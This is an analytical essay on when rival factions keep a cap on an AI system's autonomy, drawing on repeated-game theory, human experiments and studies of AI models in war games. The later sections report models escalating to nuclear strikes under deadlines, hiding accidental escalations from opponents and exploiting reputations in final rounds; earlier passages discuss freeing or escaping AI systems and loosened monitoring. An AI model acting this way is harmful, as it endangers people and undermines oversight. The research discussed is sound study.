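The war starts early because a firm at its strongest can only get weaker. Its weak rivals would promise it a large share of future profits to avoid a war, but once they became strong, they would rather fight than pay. The strong firm foresees this and attacks. With more than two firms, the same reasoning applies after each bankruptcy, until at most one is left. Wiseman proved that this happens in every Nash equilibrium.

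The example of North and South shows how much patience matters. Suppose one of them has a 70 percent chance of winning, as before, and each round there is a 10 percent chance that this advantage passes to the other side. At a discount factor of 0.9, peace is possible if whoever is stronger takes 90 of the 100. Peace is then worth about 643 to the stronger side, and war is worth 630. At 0.99, peace is worth only about 5,240 to the stronger side even if it takes all 100 while it is strong, and war is worth 6,930. Above a discount factor of about 0.92, no division of the income prevents war. Patience has this effect because the advantage lasts only ten rounds on average, which is a much smaller part of the future for a patient side than for an impatient one.

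Wiseman uses a price war between steamboat companies as an example. Between 1824 and 1826, the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, fought the Exchange Line for passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan. At one point the Union Line charged no fare and gave passengers a free dinner. The Exchange Line had far fewer resources and collapsed. The case fits the theorem's prediction of a fight to the finish, but it doesn't show that Vanderbilt attacked out of fear of becoming weaker later, since a rich firm might ruin a poor one without any such fear.

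### When the theorem fails

The theorem requires several conditions. Firms must be able to avoid bankruptcy by colluding, or they would all eventually fail anyway. Their strength must change enough over time for each to be the strongest at some point. They must be unable to commit to future prices. A firm at its strongest must also have a good enough chance of winning a price war. If a monopolist earns as much as the whole cartel did, two firms will fight when the stronger firm's chance of winning is above 50 percent. If the cartel earns 1.5 times what a monopolist would, the chance must be above 75 percent. If two firms at opposite ends of a street each serve their own half so well that together they earn twice what either could alone, no chance is high enough, because neither gains by ruining the other.

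It must also be possible to drive a rival out for good, which it wasn't in the American railroad cartel of the 1880s. Courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win more business. A railroad that ruined its rival would then have faced a competitor with lower costs, so the usual logic of repeated games still applied. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda conclude in *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…* that two very patient firms can stay in equilibrium only if neither can ruin the other without ruining itself. A third firm can relax this requirement, because a firm may spare a weak competitor if it expects cut-throat competition with the one that would be left.

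In Wiseman's model, new entrants can help hold a cartel together, though they would normally undermine it. A newcomer might risk a price war against a single survivor but would be much less willing to fight several firms, so each established firm has a reason to keep its rivals in business. Some impatience can also help, because it lowers the value of a distant monopoly relative to the immediate losses of a price war. But it also makes a quick gain from undercutting more tempting, so greater patience makes collusion easier in some of Wiseman's examples and impossible in others. In one example, two firms cannot collude if they split the profit equally but can if the stronger firm always gets 90 percent.

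### Long futures and hard bargaining

Even when neither side can be eliminated, a long future can delay restraint. North and South have to agree on the terms of a cap before they can keep it. North, which has more data centres, might want to limit the AI system's autonomy, while South might prefer to limit its computing power. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon treats cooperation as two games played in sequence. The sides first hold out for the terms they prefer, losing something every day they fail to agree, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce the agreement. A long future makes enforcement easier because retaliation matters more, but it also makes agreement harder to reach because each side would benefit from better terms for longer.

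In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. The average delay in the least efficient equilibrium is one year. If the discount rate fell to 1 percent, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of ten years. This result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. In standard bargaining models, sides that can propose any compromise and know each other's costs agree immediately.

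Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War arms race better than fear of cheating does. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued in a memo that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. His government expected the rivalry to last, and he was arguing for holding out. But verification problems also mattered, since serious negotiations on limiting missiles became possible only after satellites let each side check on the other.

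### From firms to factions

Wiseman suggests that the theorem applies naturally to countries, and *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) extends this to any number of them. In that paper's model, if the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads from one to the next. Yet many states have lived beside strong rivals for decades without fighting until one was eliminated, so either they are less patient than the theorem requires or some of its conditions do not hold.

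Defeat is often not final. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory for one side. The count doesn't measure what leaders hoped for when they started these wars, but it shows that the typical war did not end in elimination. Leventoğlu and Slantchev also ask how fighting could solve a commitment problem if both sides survive. In their model, fighting eventually destroys so much that too little is left to make a surprise attack worthwhile. Two exhausted factions might therefore be able to keep a cap that they could not keep when they were rich.

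Even a temporary victory can tempt a patient side. Suppose the loser in the first example can recover, after which the two sides share equally for ever. At a discount factor of 0.9, North still gains from war if it expects victory to last more than about three and a half rounds on average. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019) model wars in which the loser survives but the winner gains military and political power. They find that players who look ahead are usually more aggressive than those who do not.

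A real war may do more lasting damage than a price war. If fighting permanently destroyed 30 percent of the joint income, North could expect 0.7 × 70 = 49 a round after a war. That is less than the 50 it gets by sharing, so no amount of patience would make war worthwhile. A 30 percent chance that a freed AI system would take the whole prize from the winner would also reduce North's expected income to 49. If North put that risk at 20 percent, it would expect 56 a round and would attack if its discount factor were above about 0.89. Whether a patient faction holds back may therefore depend on how dangerous it believes the AI system is and whether it expects the danger to outlast the war.

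Outsiders do enter wars, but they do not reliably act like Wiseman's entrants. A victor weakened by war may face a neutral power that would not have attacked two strong states standing together. An escaped AI system could be such an entrant. That would give North a reason to keep South in existence, but only if the two expected to fight the system together. Outside support can also make peace harder. Herrera and colleagues describe Yemen's government as unable to make concessions to either the Houthi movement or the southern separatists backed by the United Arab Emirates without upsetting the other. Krainin and Wiseman find that adding countries has no consistent effect on peace.

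The last difference is that armies hide their strength. Wiseman suspects the theorem would still hold, because a firm at its own peak can assume its rivals are probably weaker. For factions, hidden strength adds a separate danger, since each side may misjudge what the other would accept. Powell notes that this uncertainty tends to fade in long civil wars, because after a few years the fighters usually know each other's abilities well. An AI system could bring the uncertainty back, because South's strength might jump if it quietly gave its system more autonomy, with no visible change at the front. North might attack because it feared such a jump, even if none had happened.

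### Different causes, different remedies

Restraint can fail both when a side has a short future and when the stakes are existential, but for nearly opposite reasons. A side with a short future cheats because it expects to be gone before it can be punished. When the stakes are existential, a side may attack because it expects to eliminate its enemy and benefit for a long time afterward.

The usual advice is to give the future more weight in each side's decisions, for example by making leaders more secure or convincing both sides that the rivalry will last. This helps when restraint fails because the future looks short, but it can make war more likely when the loser would be eliminated. With the payoffs used here, North refrains from small breaches of the cap if its discount factor, which measures its patience, is at least 0.5, but it starts a war of elimination if the factor reaches about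 0.71.

When defeat could mean elimination, the remedy is to make victory less final or less valuable. South could keep forces that would survive its defeat, or outside powers could promise to restore it. Krainin and Wiseman find that among countries with limited patience, peace is easier to sustain when they are equally strong or when something preserves the inequalities between them. Detecting breaches faster would help less here than when the problem is a short future, because a warning is useful only if South can still act on it. Unusually, a credible guarantee that South will survive any defeat addresses both causes, because it gives South a future worth protecting and prevents North from making a permanent gain.

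Existential stakes give a winning side another reason to break restraint first, since it may want to use its lead before losing it. If that is its motive, its leaders' letters and minutes should show them worrying about the enemy's recovery rather than its imminent collapse.

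## Laboratory experiments with people

In theory, a long future supports restraint when the loser survives to retaliate and encourages attack when the winner keeps everything for good. Experimenters have tested both claims by pairing anonymous strangers, paying them according to their choices and varying the continuation probability, the chance that another round will follow. For a player who only wants money, this probability works like the discount factor.

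### When both players survive

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had people play prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. For comparison, other groups played games of exactly one, two or four rounds (Dal Bó, *Description of data and command files*). People cooperated more when another round was more likely, much as the theory predicts. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, notes that this was due to the chance of another round, not just the larger number of rounds. In the games with a fixed end, by their last game, people cooperated in 9 to 13 percent of choices when there were two rounds and 20 to 22 percent when there were four.

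Restraint can fail even when another round is likely. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 games. When the chance of another round was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, people cooperated less as they gained experience. But an earlier version of the paper stresses that even when the chance was high enough, experienced players found cooperation hard to establish.

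### When everyone knows the last round

Backward induction predicts that people who know when the game will end will defect from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by reanalyzing five earlier experiments with a total of 340 participants and running a new one with students at New York University. In the three earlier experiments that used ten-round games, 36 to 61 percent of participants cooperated in round one of their first game, and only 14 to 22 percent in round ten. By their last game, 67 to 93 percent cooperated in round one and 0 to 27 percent in round ten.

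As people gained experience, they cooperated more at the start of a game and, in most cases, less at the end. This pattern had led earlier researchers to opposite conclusions about whether people learn to defect sooner or later. Embrey and colleagues found that beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most settle on a simpler rule. They cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect. As the erratic early defections disappear, the average first defection can move later. But among pairs that cooperated in round one of the new experiment's eight-round game, the one most favorable to cooperation, the first defection came earlier with experience. The most common round for a first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

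Cooperation unravels slowly because a player who defects too early loses several rounds of cooperation with people who would have continued. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated many more games than anyone could play in a laboratory. In the version of the game most favorable to cooperation, more than 80 percent of simulated players still cooperated in round one after 1,000 games, although the rate was falling. In the other three versions, which had fewer rounds or more tempting payoffs for defecting, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

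They also found a good predictor of whether people cooperate in the first round. Suppose a player must choose between the grim trigger and defecting throughout, and expects the other player to follow one of the same two rules. The two choices are worth the same when the chance that the other player follows the grim trigger is

ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

H is the number of rounds, g is the extra gain from cheating someone who cooperates, and ℓ is the loss from being cheated compared with mutual defection. Both g and ℓ are expressed as multiples of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In a five-month war with the payoffs used for North and South, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5, so North should try the concession cap if it sees at least a one-in-seven chance that South will reciprocate. But if North's payoff for a month of keeping the cap while South did not were −9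 instead of 0, it would need to see at least a 63 percent chance. An AI system that could do great damage in a single month would therefore make a cap much harder to start.

Embrey and colleagues tested this measure with two games for which it was the same, about 41 percent. One had eight rounds and a strong temptation to cheat, and the other had four rounds and a weaker temptation. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40 and 60 percent in both games, with no statistically significant difference between them. More rounds therefore seem to increase cooperation because they make it more valuable, not because people find it hard to reason backward from a distant end.

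### People who refuse to defect first

Most laboratory sessions last only an hour or two, too short to show where unraveling stops. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and brought the same people back online for 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who finished each played up to 400 ten-round games with randomly assigned partners.

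For about a week, players gradually began defecting earlier in the game. From day seven on, Mao and colleagues detected no further day-to-day change. Players who planned to defect usually did so in one of the last three rounds, and overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent throughout.

The likely reason is that 36 of the 94 players hardly ever defected first. They retaliated when a partner cheated them, but started the next game by cooperating again. From the second day on, they earned clearly less than the others. In a survey afterward, some players said they cooperated because they cared about the other person's earnings or would have felt guilty about cheating. Others thought cooperation paid in the long run, and a few gave no reason.

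Mao and colleagues then simulated a population in which everyone except the committed cooperators tried to earn as much as possible. Without any committed cooperators, defection spread back to round one. With 40 percent, it spread back only to a point near the end of the game, as it had among real people, and stayed there for at least 4,000 games. The critical share was about 10 percent, close to the 11 percent that Embrey and colleagues' formula gives for this game.

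Embrey and colleagues are less optimistic. When they removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, unraveling sped up only a little. But their forecast of 1,000 games is based on at most 30 real games per student, while Mao and colleagues watched people play hundreds of games. For a game with payoffs this favorable, the longer record is better evidence that unraveling can stop. However, Mao and colleagues' players could guess that they would keep meeting members of the same group, which may have helped stop the unraveling.

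The committed cooperators preserved restraint for most of the game but seldom to the end. If two in five people refuse to defect first, a random pair will consist of two such people only 16 percent of the time, which is consistent with the 15 to 20 percent of games that ended without any defection. The same late failure would be a serious weakness in a concession cap, because freeing an AI system in the last month of a war could do as much lasting harm as freeing it in the first.

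### When one fight settles everything

McBride and Skaperdas used the same three continuation probabilities as Dal Bó but changed what happens after a fight. Each round, two players split a 100-point prize evenly and must each spend 30 points on arms, which leaves each with 20. If either chooses to fight, the fight destroys 30 points of that round's prize and the computer picks a winner at random. In every later round, the winner gets the full 100 points and needs no arms, while the loser gets nothing.

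Because the players are equally strong, the choice depends on what they can expect to earn between them. A fight costs them the value it destroys, D, once. It also saves their combined spending on arms, A, in every later round. If p is the continuation probability, the expected number of later rounds is

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p).

Fighting therefore pays when A × p/(1 − p) is greater than D, which can be rearranged as

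p > D/(A + D).

Here D is 30 and A is 60, so the threshold is 30/90, or one third. The same condition holds in McBride and Skaperdas's more general model, where the sides may differ in strength and one can pay the other to keep the peace.

They tested this on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The instructions avoided the language of war and called the two options "split" and "flip". Each student made one choice that applied for the whole match, and then met a new opponent.

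| Continuation probability | Average points from sharing | Average points from fighting | Choices to fight | Matches that stayed peaceful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

One player's choice was enough to start a fight, so peace was much rarer than the individual choices might suggest. The large jump in fighting between 0 and 0.5 fits the predicted threshold. The further rise at 0.75 could be chance, even though the average advantage of fighting had grown from 15 points to 75. Most students seem to have noticed that fighting had become the better option, but the size of the advantage seems to have had little effect on their choices.

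These results are compatible with Dal Bó's. When another round is likely, a player who cheats in Dal Bó's game will probably face the same opponent again, whereas a beaten opponent in McBride and Skaperdas's game can't retaliate.

However, the students may have fought for reasons other than aggression. At 0.5 and 0.75, fighting raised both players' average earnings because it ended spending on arms. It was more like two people agreeing to toss a coin for a shop than North attacking South. The students also had no way to agree on lower arms spending, which would have made peace more attractive. If each had needed only 10 points for arms, the threshold would have risen from one third to three fifths. A concession cap might help similarly if it let each side deter the other with fewer resources, since each would then gain less by eliminating the other.

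### When one side expects to weaken

Tingley tested the commitment problem that a shift in power creates. In each round, one player proposes how to divide a prize worth 1, and a second player accepts or fights. If they fight, each player loses 0.2 and the winner keeps the whole prize for the rest of the game. The second player has a 70 percent chance of winning a fight in the first round but only a 30 percent chance in later rounds.

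With a continuation probability of 0.7, fighting at once is worth about 2.13 to the responder. Accepting even the whole first-round prize is worth 1.56, because the proposer will offer little once the balance has shifted. The responder should therefore fight no matter what the proposer offers. With a continuation probability of 0.3, the responder should accept any offer of about 73 percent or more.

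Tingley assigned 36 students to each continuation probability. Each student met every other student in their session once, and then they repeated the whole sequence. The first time through, responders rejected 54 percent of opening offers when the future was long and 55 percent when it was short. The second time, they rejected 63 percent and 51 percent. If the length of the future made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, so this is fairly weak support for the theory. The result was much clearer for generous offers of 70 percent or more. Experienced responders rejected 61 percent of these when the future was long and 35 percent when it was short.

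Fights were common even when the future was short, partly because proposers offered too little. Their average offer the second time through was 63 percent, well below the 73 percent required in theory. A rising power may therefore face a war it could have avoided with a larger offer, because it misjudges what its rival needs.

### Making victory less valuable

If a permanent prize encourages war, shrinking the prize should discourage it. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith, Houser and colleagues, 2014) adapted McBride and Skaperdas's game for 108 people at George Mason University. Players first bought up to five units of arms, then chose whether to share or fight. The game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. In one version, a fight always destroyed 10 of the prize's 100 points. In another, it destroyed 10 points for every unit of arms that either player had bought. The damage was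 permanent in both versions.

Players chose to fight 72.4 percent of the time when the damage was fixed and 37.5 percent when it grew with arms. The first figure is close to McBride and Skaperdas's 66 percent, which is some evidence that their result was not peculiar to one group of students. But Smith and colleagues did not vary the continuation probability, so they did not retest whether a longer future causes more fighting. Their comparison also changed both how the damage was determined and how large it was. When damage grew with arms, players bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60 points instead of 10. Players may have fought less simply because fighting destroyed more.

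For North and South, the closest equivalent is an AI system that becomes more dangerous with every concession. If both governments knew that a final bidding war would ruin most of what they were fighting over, they would have less reason to start one. The players in this experiment knew exactly how much each unit would destroy, but governments would have to estimate the damage, and a government that wanted the system's help might easily underestimate it.

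After the fighting, a loser can also reduce the value of victory. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, let two players each divide an endowment between earning income and fighting. If either player spent anything on fighting, a lottery picked the winner, with better odds for whoever had spent more. The winner then decided how much of the loser's income to take.

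In one experiment, the winner of a fight decided how much of the loser's income to take. When losers could not respond, players who met a new opponent each round spent 63 percent of their endowment on fighting, and winners took 98 percent of the loser's income. In a second version, losers could destroy their income before they knew how much the winner would take. Many did, but spending on fighting fell only to 57 percent, a drop that could be due to chance, and players earned no more on average. In a third version, losers could wait to see the winner's demand before deciding whether to destroy anything. Spending on fighting fell to 46 percent, winners demanded about 65 percent of the loser's income, and average earnings rose from 37 to 47 percent of the endowment.

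A loser who waits to hear the winner's terms before doing damage gives the winner a reason to ask for less. South might therefore gain more from keeping forces that could still resist after a defeat than from wrecking everything in advance. If South freed its AI system before hearing North's terms, it would lose that bargaining power, and North could no longer prevent the damage by asking for less.

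Lacomba and colleagues also found that underdogs drove escalation. In the version where losers could do nothing, average spending on fighting rose from 52 to 72 percent of the endowment over ten rounds. Players who faced the worse odds in one round spent more in the next, while those who were ahead did not cut back by a similar amount. This is one of the few direct signs in these experiments that being behind makes people fight harder.

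When pairs played the same version together for ten rounds, 13 of 38 reached a lasting peace. Five were at peace from the start. In the other eight, one player first had to risk spending nothing on fighting. If the winner of that round then took a relatively small share, peace followed 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent after a larger share. The pairs that reached peace spent nothing on fighting from round four until the last round, when some started again. A winner who took less could therefore start a peace, but it was still at risk because the players knew when the game would end.

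### From students to leaders who face ruin

None of these people could lose much. Tingley's students earned about $17 or $24 on average, depending on the group, and McBride and Skaperdas's earned about $32. McBride and Skaperdas gave everyone enough points at the start to prevent bankruptcy, because they feared that players close to bankruptcy would take wild risks. That was sensible in an experiment about patience, but it removed the situation in which a leader might gamble for resurrection.

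Smith and colleagues accidentally came closer to testing how people act when they face ruin. They rounded any loss in a match up to zero, so a player who was already going to lose money had nothing more to lose in that match. In the versions with expensive arms, players' earnings would otherwise have been negative about 30 percent of the time. Smith and colleagues checked whether such losses made people more likely to fight later and found slight evidence that they did, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. This is a poor substitute for an experiment in which some players face real ruin and others do not.

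These experiments also differ from war in an important way because both players face the same probability that the game will continue. When that probability falls, the future gets shorter for both. In war, a losing faction may have only weeks left while its enemy expects to last for decades. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the endangered side would break a restraint first, or whether the stronger side would anticipate this and act first.

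Relying on students as subjects may be less of a problem than it seems, at least for the direction of the effects. Mao and colleagues' players were aged 18 to 61 and came from 31 American states, and they showed the same drop in cooperation near the end as students do. Tingley leaves open whether the findings apply to political leaders but sees no clear reason why non-students would react to a longer future in the opposite way. The exact percentages may not generalize, since even students changed their behavior when the payoffs changed.

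Leaders also get less practice. Most will face total defeat no more than once, while Mao and colleagues' players went through hundreds of endings. Cooperation drops in the last round even in people's first game, so this could easily happen with a leader too. But players shift toward earlier defection only gradually, over many games, and Tingley's main effect appeared only the second time through. Advisers might make up for a leader's inexperience by working out the consequences in advance. Tingley looked for something similar in students who played after a lecture on repeated games. They were 9 percentage points more likely to fight than students who had not yet heard it, but the plausible range ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

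Anonymity removes influences that could help or hinder restraint. The players had no dead to avenge, which probably made restraint easier. They also had no way to negotiate and no allies, voters or generals to answer to, which might have made a limit harder to keep.

The most encouraging finding here is that some people refused to defect first, but it is probably also the hardest to apply to war. These people gave up part of an average income of $4.47 a day. A president who refused to be the first to exceed the concession cap might lose the country, and generals who disagreed could try to install someone who would exceed it.

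## War games and repeated games played by AI models

A president who is losing a war may ask an AI model for advice, so how these models respond to deadlines could affect whether a faction stays restrained. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents a test of how AI models answer nuclear-policy questions. But an AI adviser can do damage without controlling the decision. Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI systems could help start such a war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, overloading leaders with information and speeding up escalation. A model that recommends more extreme steps as a deadline approaches would add to that danger, while one that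 recommends the same restraint throughout might steady a leader tempted to gamble.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. The fictional countries loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army.

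Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intended action and secretly chose their real one, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender, through protests, ground offensives and tactical nuclear strikes, to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. A single tactical nuclear strike scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850. Whoever chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

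Nine games were open-ended, apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory would win. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
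| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. The median score for its most extreme action in a game rose from 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Claude's median score for its most extreme action was near 850 in both conditions. Claude won less often under deadlines mainly because it lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2, whereas it had won all three of their open-ended games.

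In one of those games, the two models competed for mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 was losing on the last turn. It wrote, "We are currently behind, and there is no future turn to recover." It then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another, Claude was close to total victory one turn before the deadline and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

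GPT-5.2 was behind in both games, so its behavior fits a gamble for resurrection at least as well as it fits the logic of a known last round. Payne's rules encouraged such a gamble because territory decided the winner, and a country that lost narrowly and kept its cities did no better than one that lost everything.

The same rules help explain why no model in Payne's study ever made a concession, though eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Both are possible, but a concession in this game also gave away the only thing that counted toward winning,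 whereas a real government might give up a province to save its capital.

Threats of retaliation did little to restrain the models. After a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases.

### Was it the deadline?

Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios and did not vary them separately. Three of the four deadline scenarios also had unusually high stakes. In the contest over minerals, the loser got nothing. In a second, the side that hesitated to strike first faced "total annihilation". In a third, defeat meant the end of the regime and prison or execution for its leaders, and the briefing required the models to consider all options. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these stakes as much as to the deadline.

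In the fourth deadline scenario, a standoff over a strategic territory, players risked only a serious strategic defeat, no worse than what they risked in the open-ended games. GPT-5.2 still reached 850 and 950 in its two standoff games and won both. This is some evidence that the deadline mattered by itself, although one side also read in its briefing that it was weaker on the ground and had to rely on nuclear deterrence. Payne mentions earlier runs of the annihilation scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still preferred to de-escalate. Comparing those runs with the deadline version comes closer to isolating the deadline's effect, but they are not among the 21 games.

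There were also few games. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as no wins in four games versus six wins in eight would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the accident rule and the headlines based on it. But GPT-5.2's change under deadlines does not depend on the accidents. Counting those two games at the levels it chose lowers its median peak from 900 only to about 790. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on turn four of the annihilation scenario,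 well before the deadline.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. A concession cap could fail in the same way. If South's engineers loosened an AI system's monitoring by mistake and South didn't tell North, North would probably think the breach was deliberate.

Other war games have turned out differently. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a bitter border dispute. They expected escalation because of Payne's results and earlier ones. But in the first version of the game, before the researchers raised the stakes, both sides avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English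 and asks whether prompts in other languages could strengthen a model's restraint.

Matlin (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that no war game run with language models should inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit. One worry is that a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Payne avoided this problem by calculating outcomes with fixed rules. Matlin argues that such games should be used as stress tests for AI agents, and Payne's results are most useful when read that way. They show that a model that looks restrained in one setting can become extreme in another, but not how often this would happen in a real crisis.

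### When the game may end at any time

A prisoner's dilemma isolates the effect of the length of the future much better than a simulated war does. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used the same payoffs as in the example of North and South. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the prompt stated that chance. The players included two small AI models and ten simple programmed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and the grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the researchers added copies of the most successful players and removed the least successful.

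| Chance of the match ending after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. When that chance was only 25 percent, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, much as the theory predicts.

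OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept cooperating. Its cooperation rate rose to 96 percent, but this may not mean that it became more trusting, because these matches averaged only about 1.3 rounds and it had few chances to retaliate. Still, it did not adapt to the short matches, and other players exploited it. No copies of it remained by the third phase, and by the fifth, two thirds of the players were copies of Gemini.

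Payne and Alloui-Cros also studied the models' written explanations for their moves, using two other AI models to classify a sample of about 3,200. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of 148 explanations, and GPT-4o mini did so in only 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 percent chance of ending but cooperated anyway, because this could "foster trust" if the match went on. Ten explanations are too few to show how typical this was, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

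Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once, so small differences, such as Gemini's drop from 85 to 77 percent, could be due to chance, though the drop to 2 percent almost certainly wasn't. Both models are also small by 2026 standards and several generations old.

### When everyone knows the last round

A much larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026), tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts stated the number of rounds, so the models knew exactly when a game would end. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated at different points in ten-round games.

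| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro shows an almost pure endgame effect. It cooperated as often in round nine as in round eight, then never in round ten. It seems to have reasoned back only one step from the end, since defection did not spread to earlier rounds. Affonso compares it to the opportunist, described by Kreps and colleagues, who builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end.

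Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 show no endgame effect. They cooperated in 57 to 59 percent of final rounds, but their opponents were programmed strategies, some of which defected often or always. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and about 5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. Its cooperation rate in round ten, the final round, is therefore what one would expect from a player that reciprocates and ignores the approaching end. According to Affonso, people usually cooperate in only 10 to 20 percent of final rounds.

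Affonso suggests that these Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their explanations refer to fairness even in the last round, but does not rule out that they fail to apply backward induction. If a government relied on a model that was merely overlooking the last round, an official could undo its restraint by pointing out that retaliation is no longer possible. The same remark should have less effect on a model that values cooperation for its own sake.

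Affonso ran each of the larger models against each programmed opponent only once per game and did not test the models against one another. Small differences, such as the fall from 65 to 56 percent for Opus 4.5, are therefore unreliable. These limits don't undermine the main contrast, because Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 of its cooperation games.

### How much depends on the model

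The endgame effect varies too much between models to say much about how "AI" in general behaves near the end of a game. A model whose behavior doesn't change with a deadline also isn't necessarily safe. GPT-5 Nano had almost no endgame effect because it defected from the start, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as extreme in Payne's open-ended crises as in those with deadlines. A faction that wanted to preserve a concession cap would need a model that was restrained early and stayed restrained.

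The company that made a model is a poor predictor of how it behaves near the end of a game. GPT-4o mini did not change its play when the future was short, while GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in the last round and GPT-5.2 changed sharply under deadlines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both responded strongly to the end of a game, but Gemini 3 Flash was about equally aggressive in Payne's simulation with and without a deadline. Even successive versions of a model can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine, while Sonnet 4.6 cooperated at the same rate in both. A defense ministry that installed a routine update could therefore get different advice near the end of a war without knowing it.

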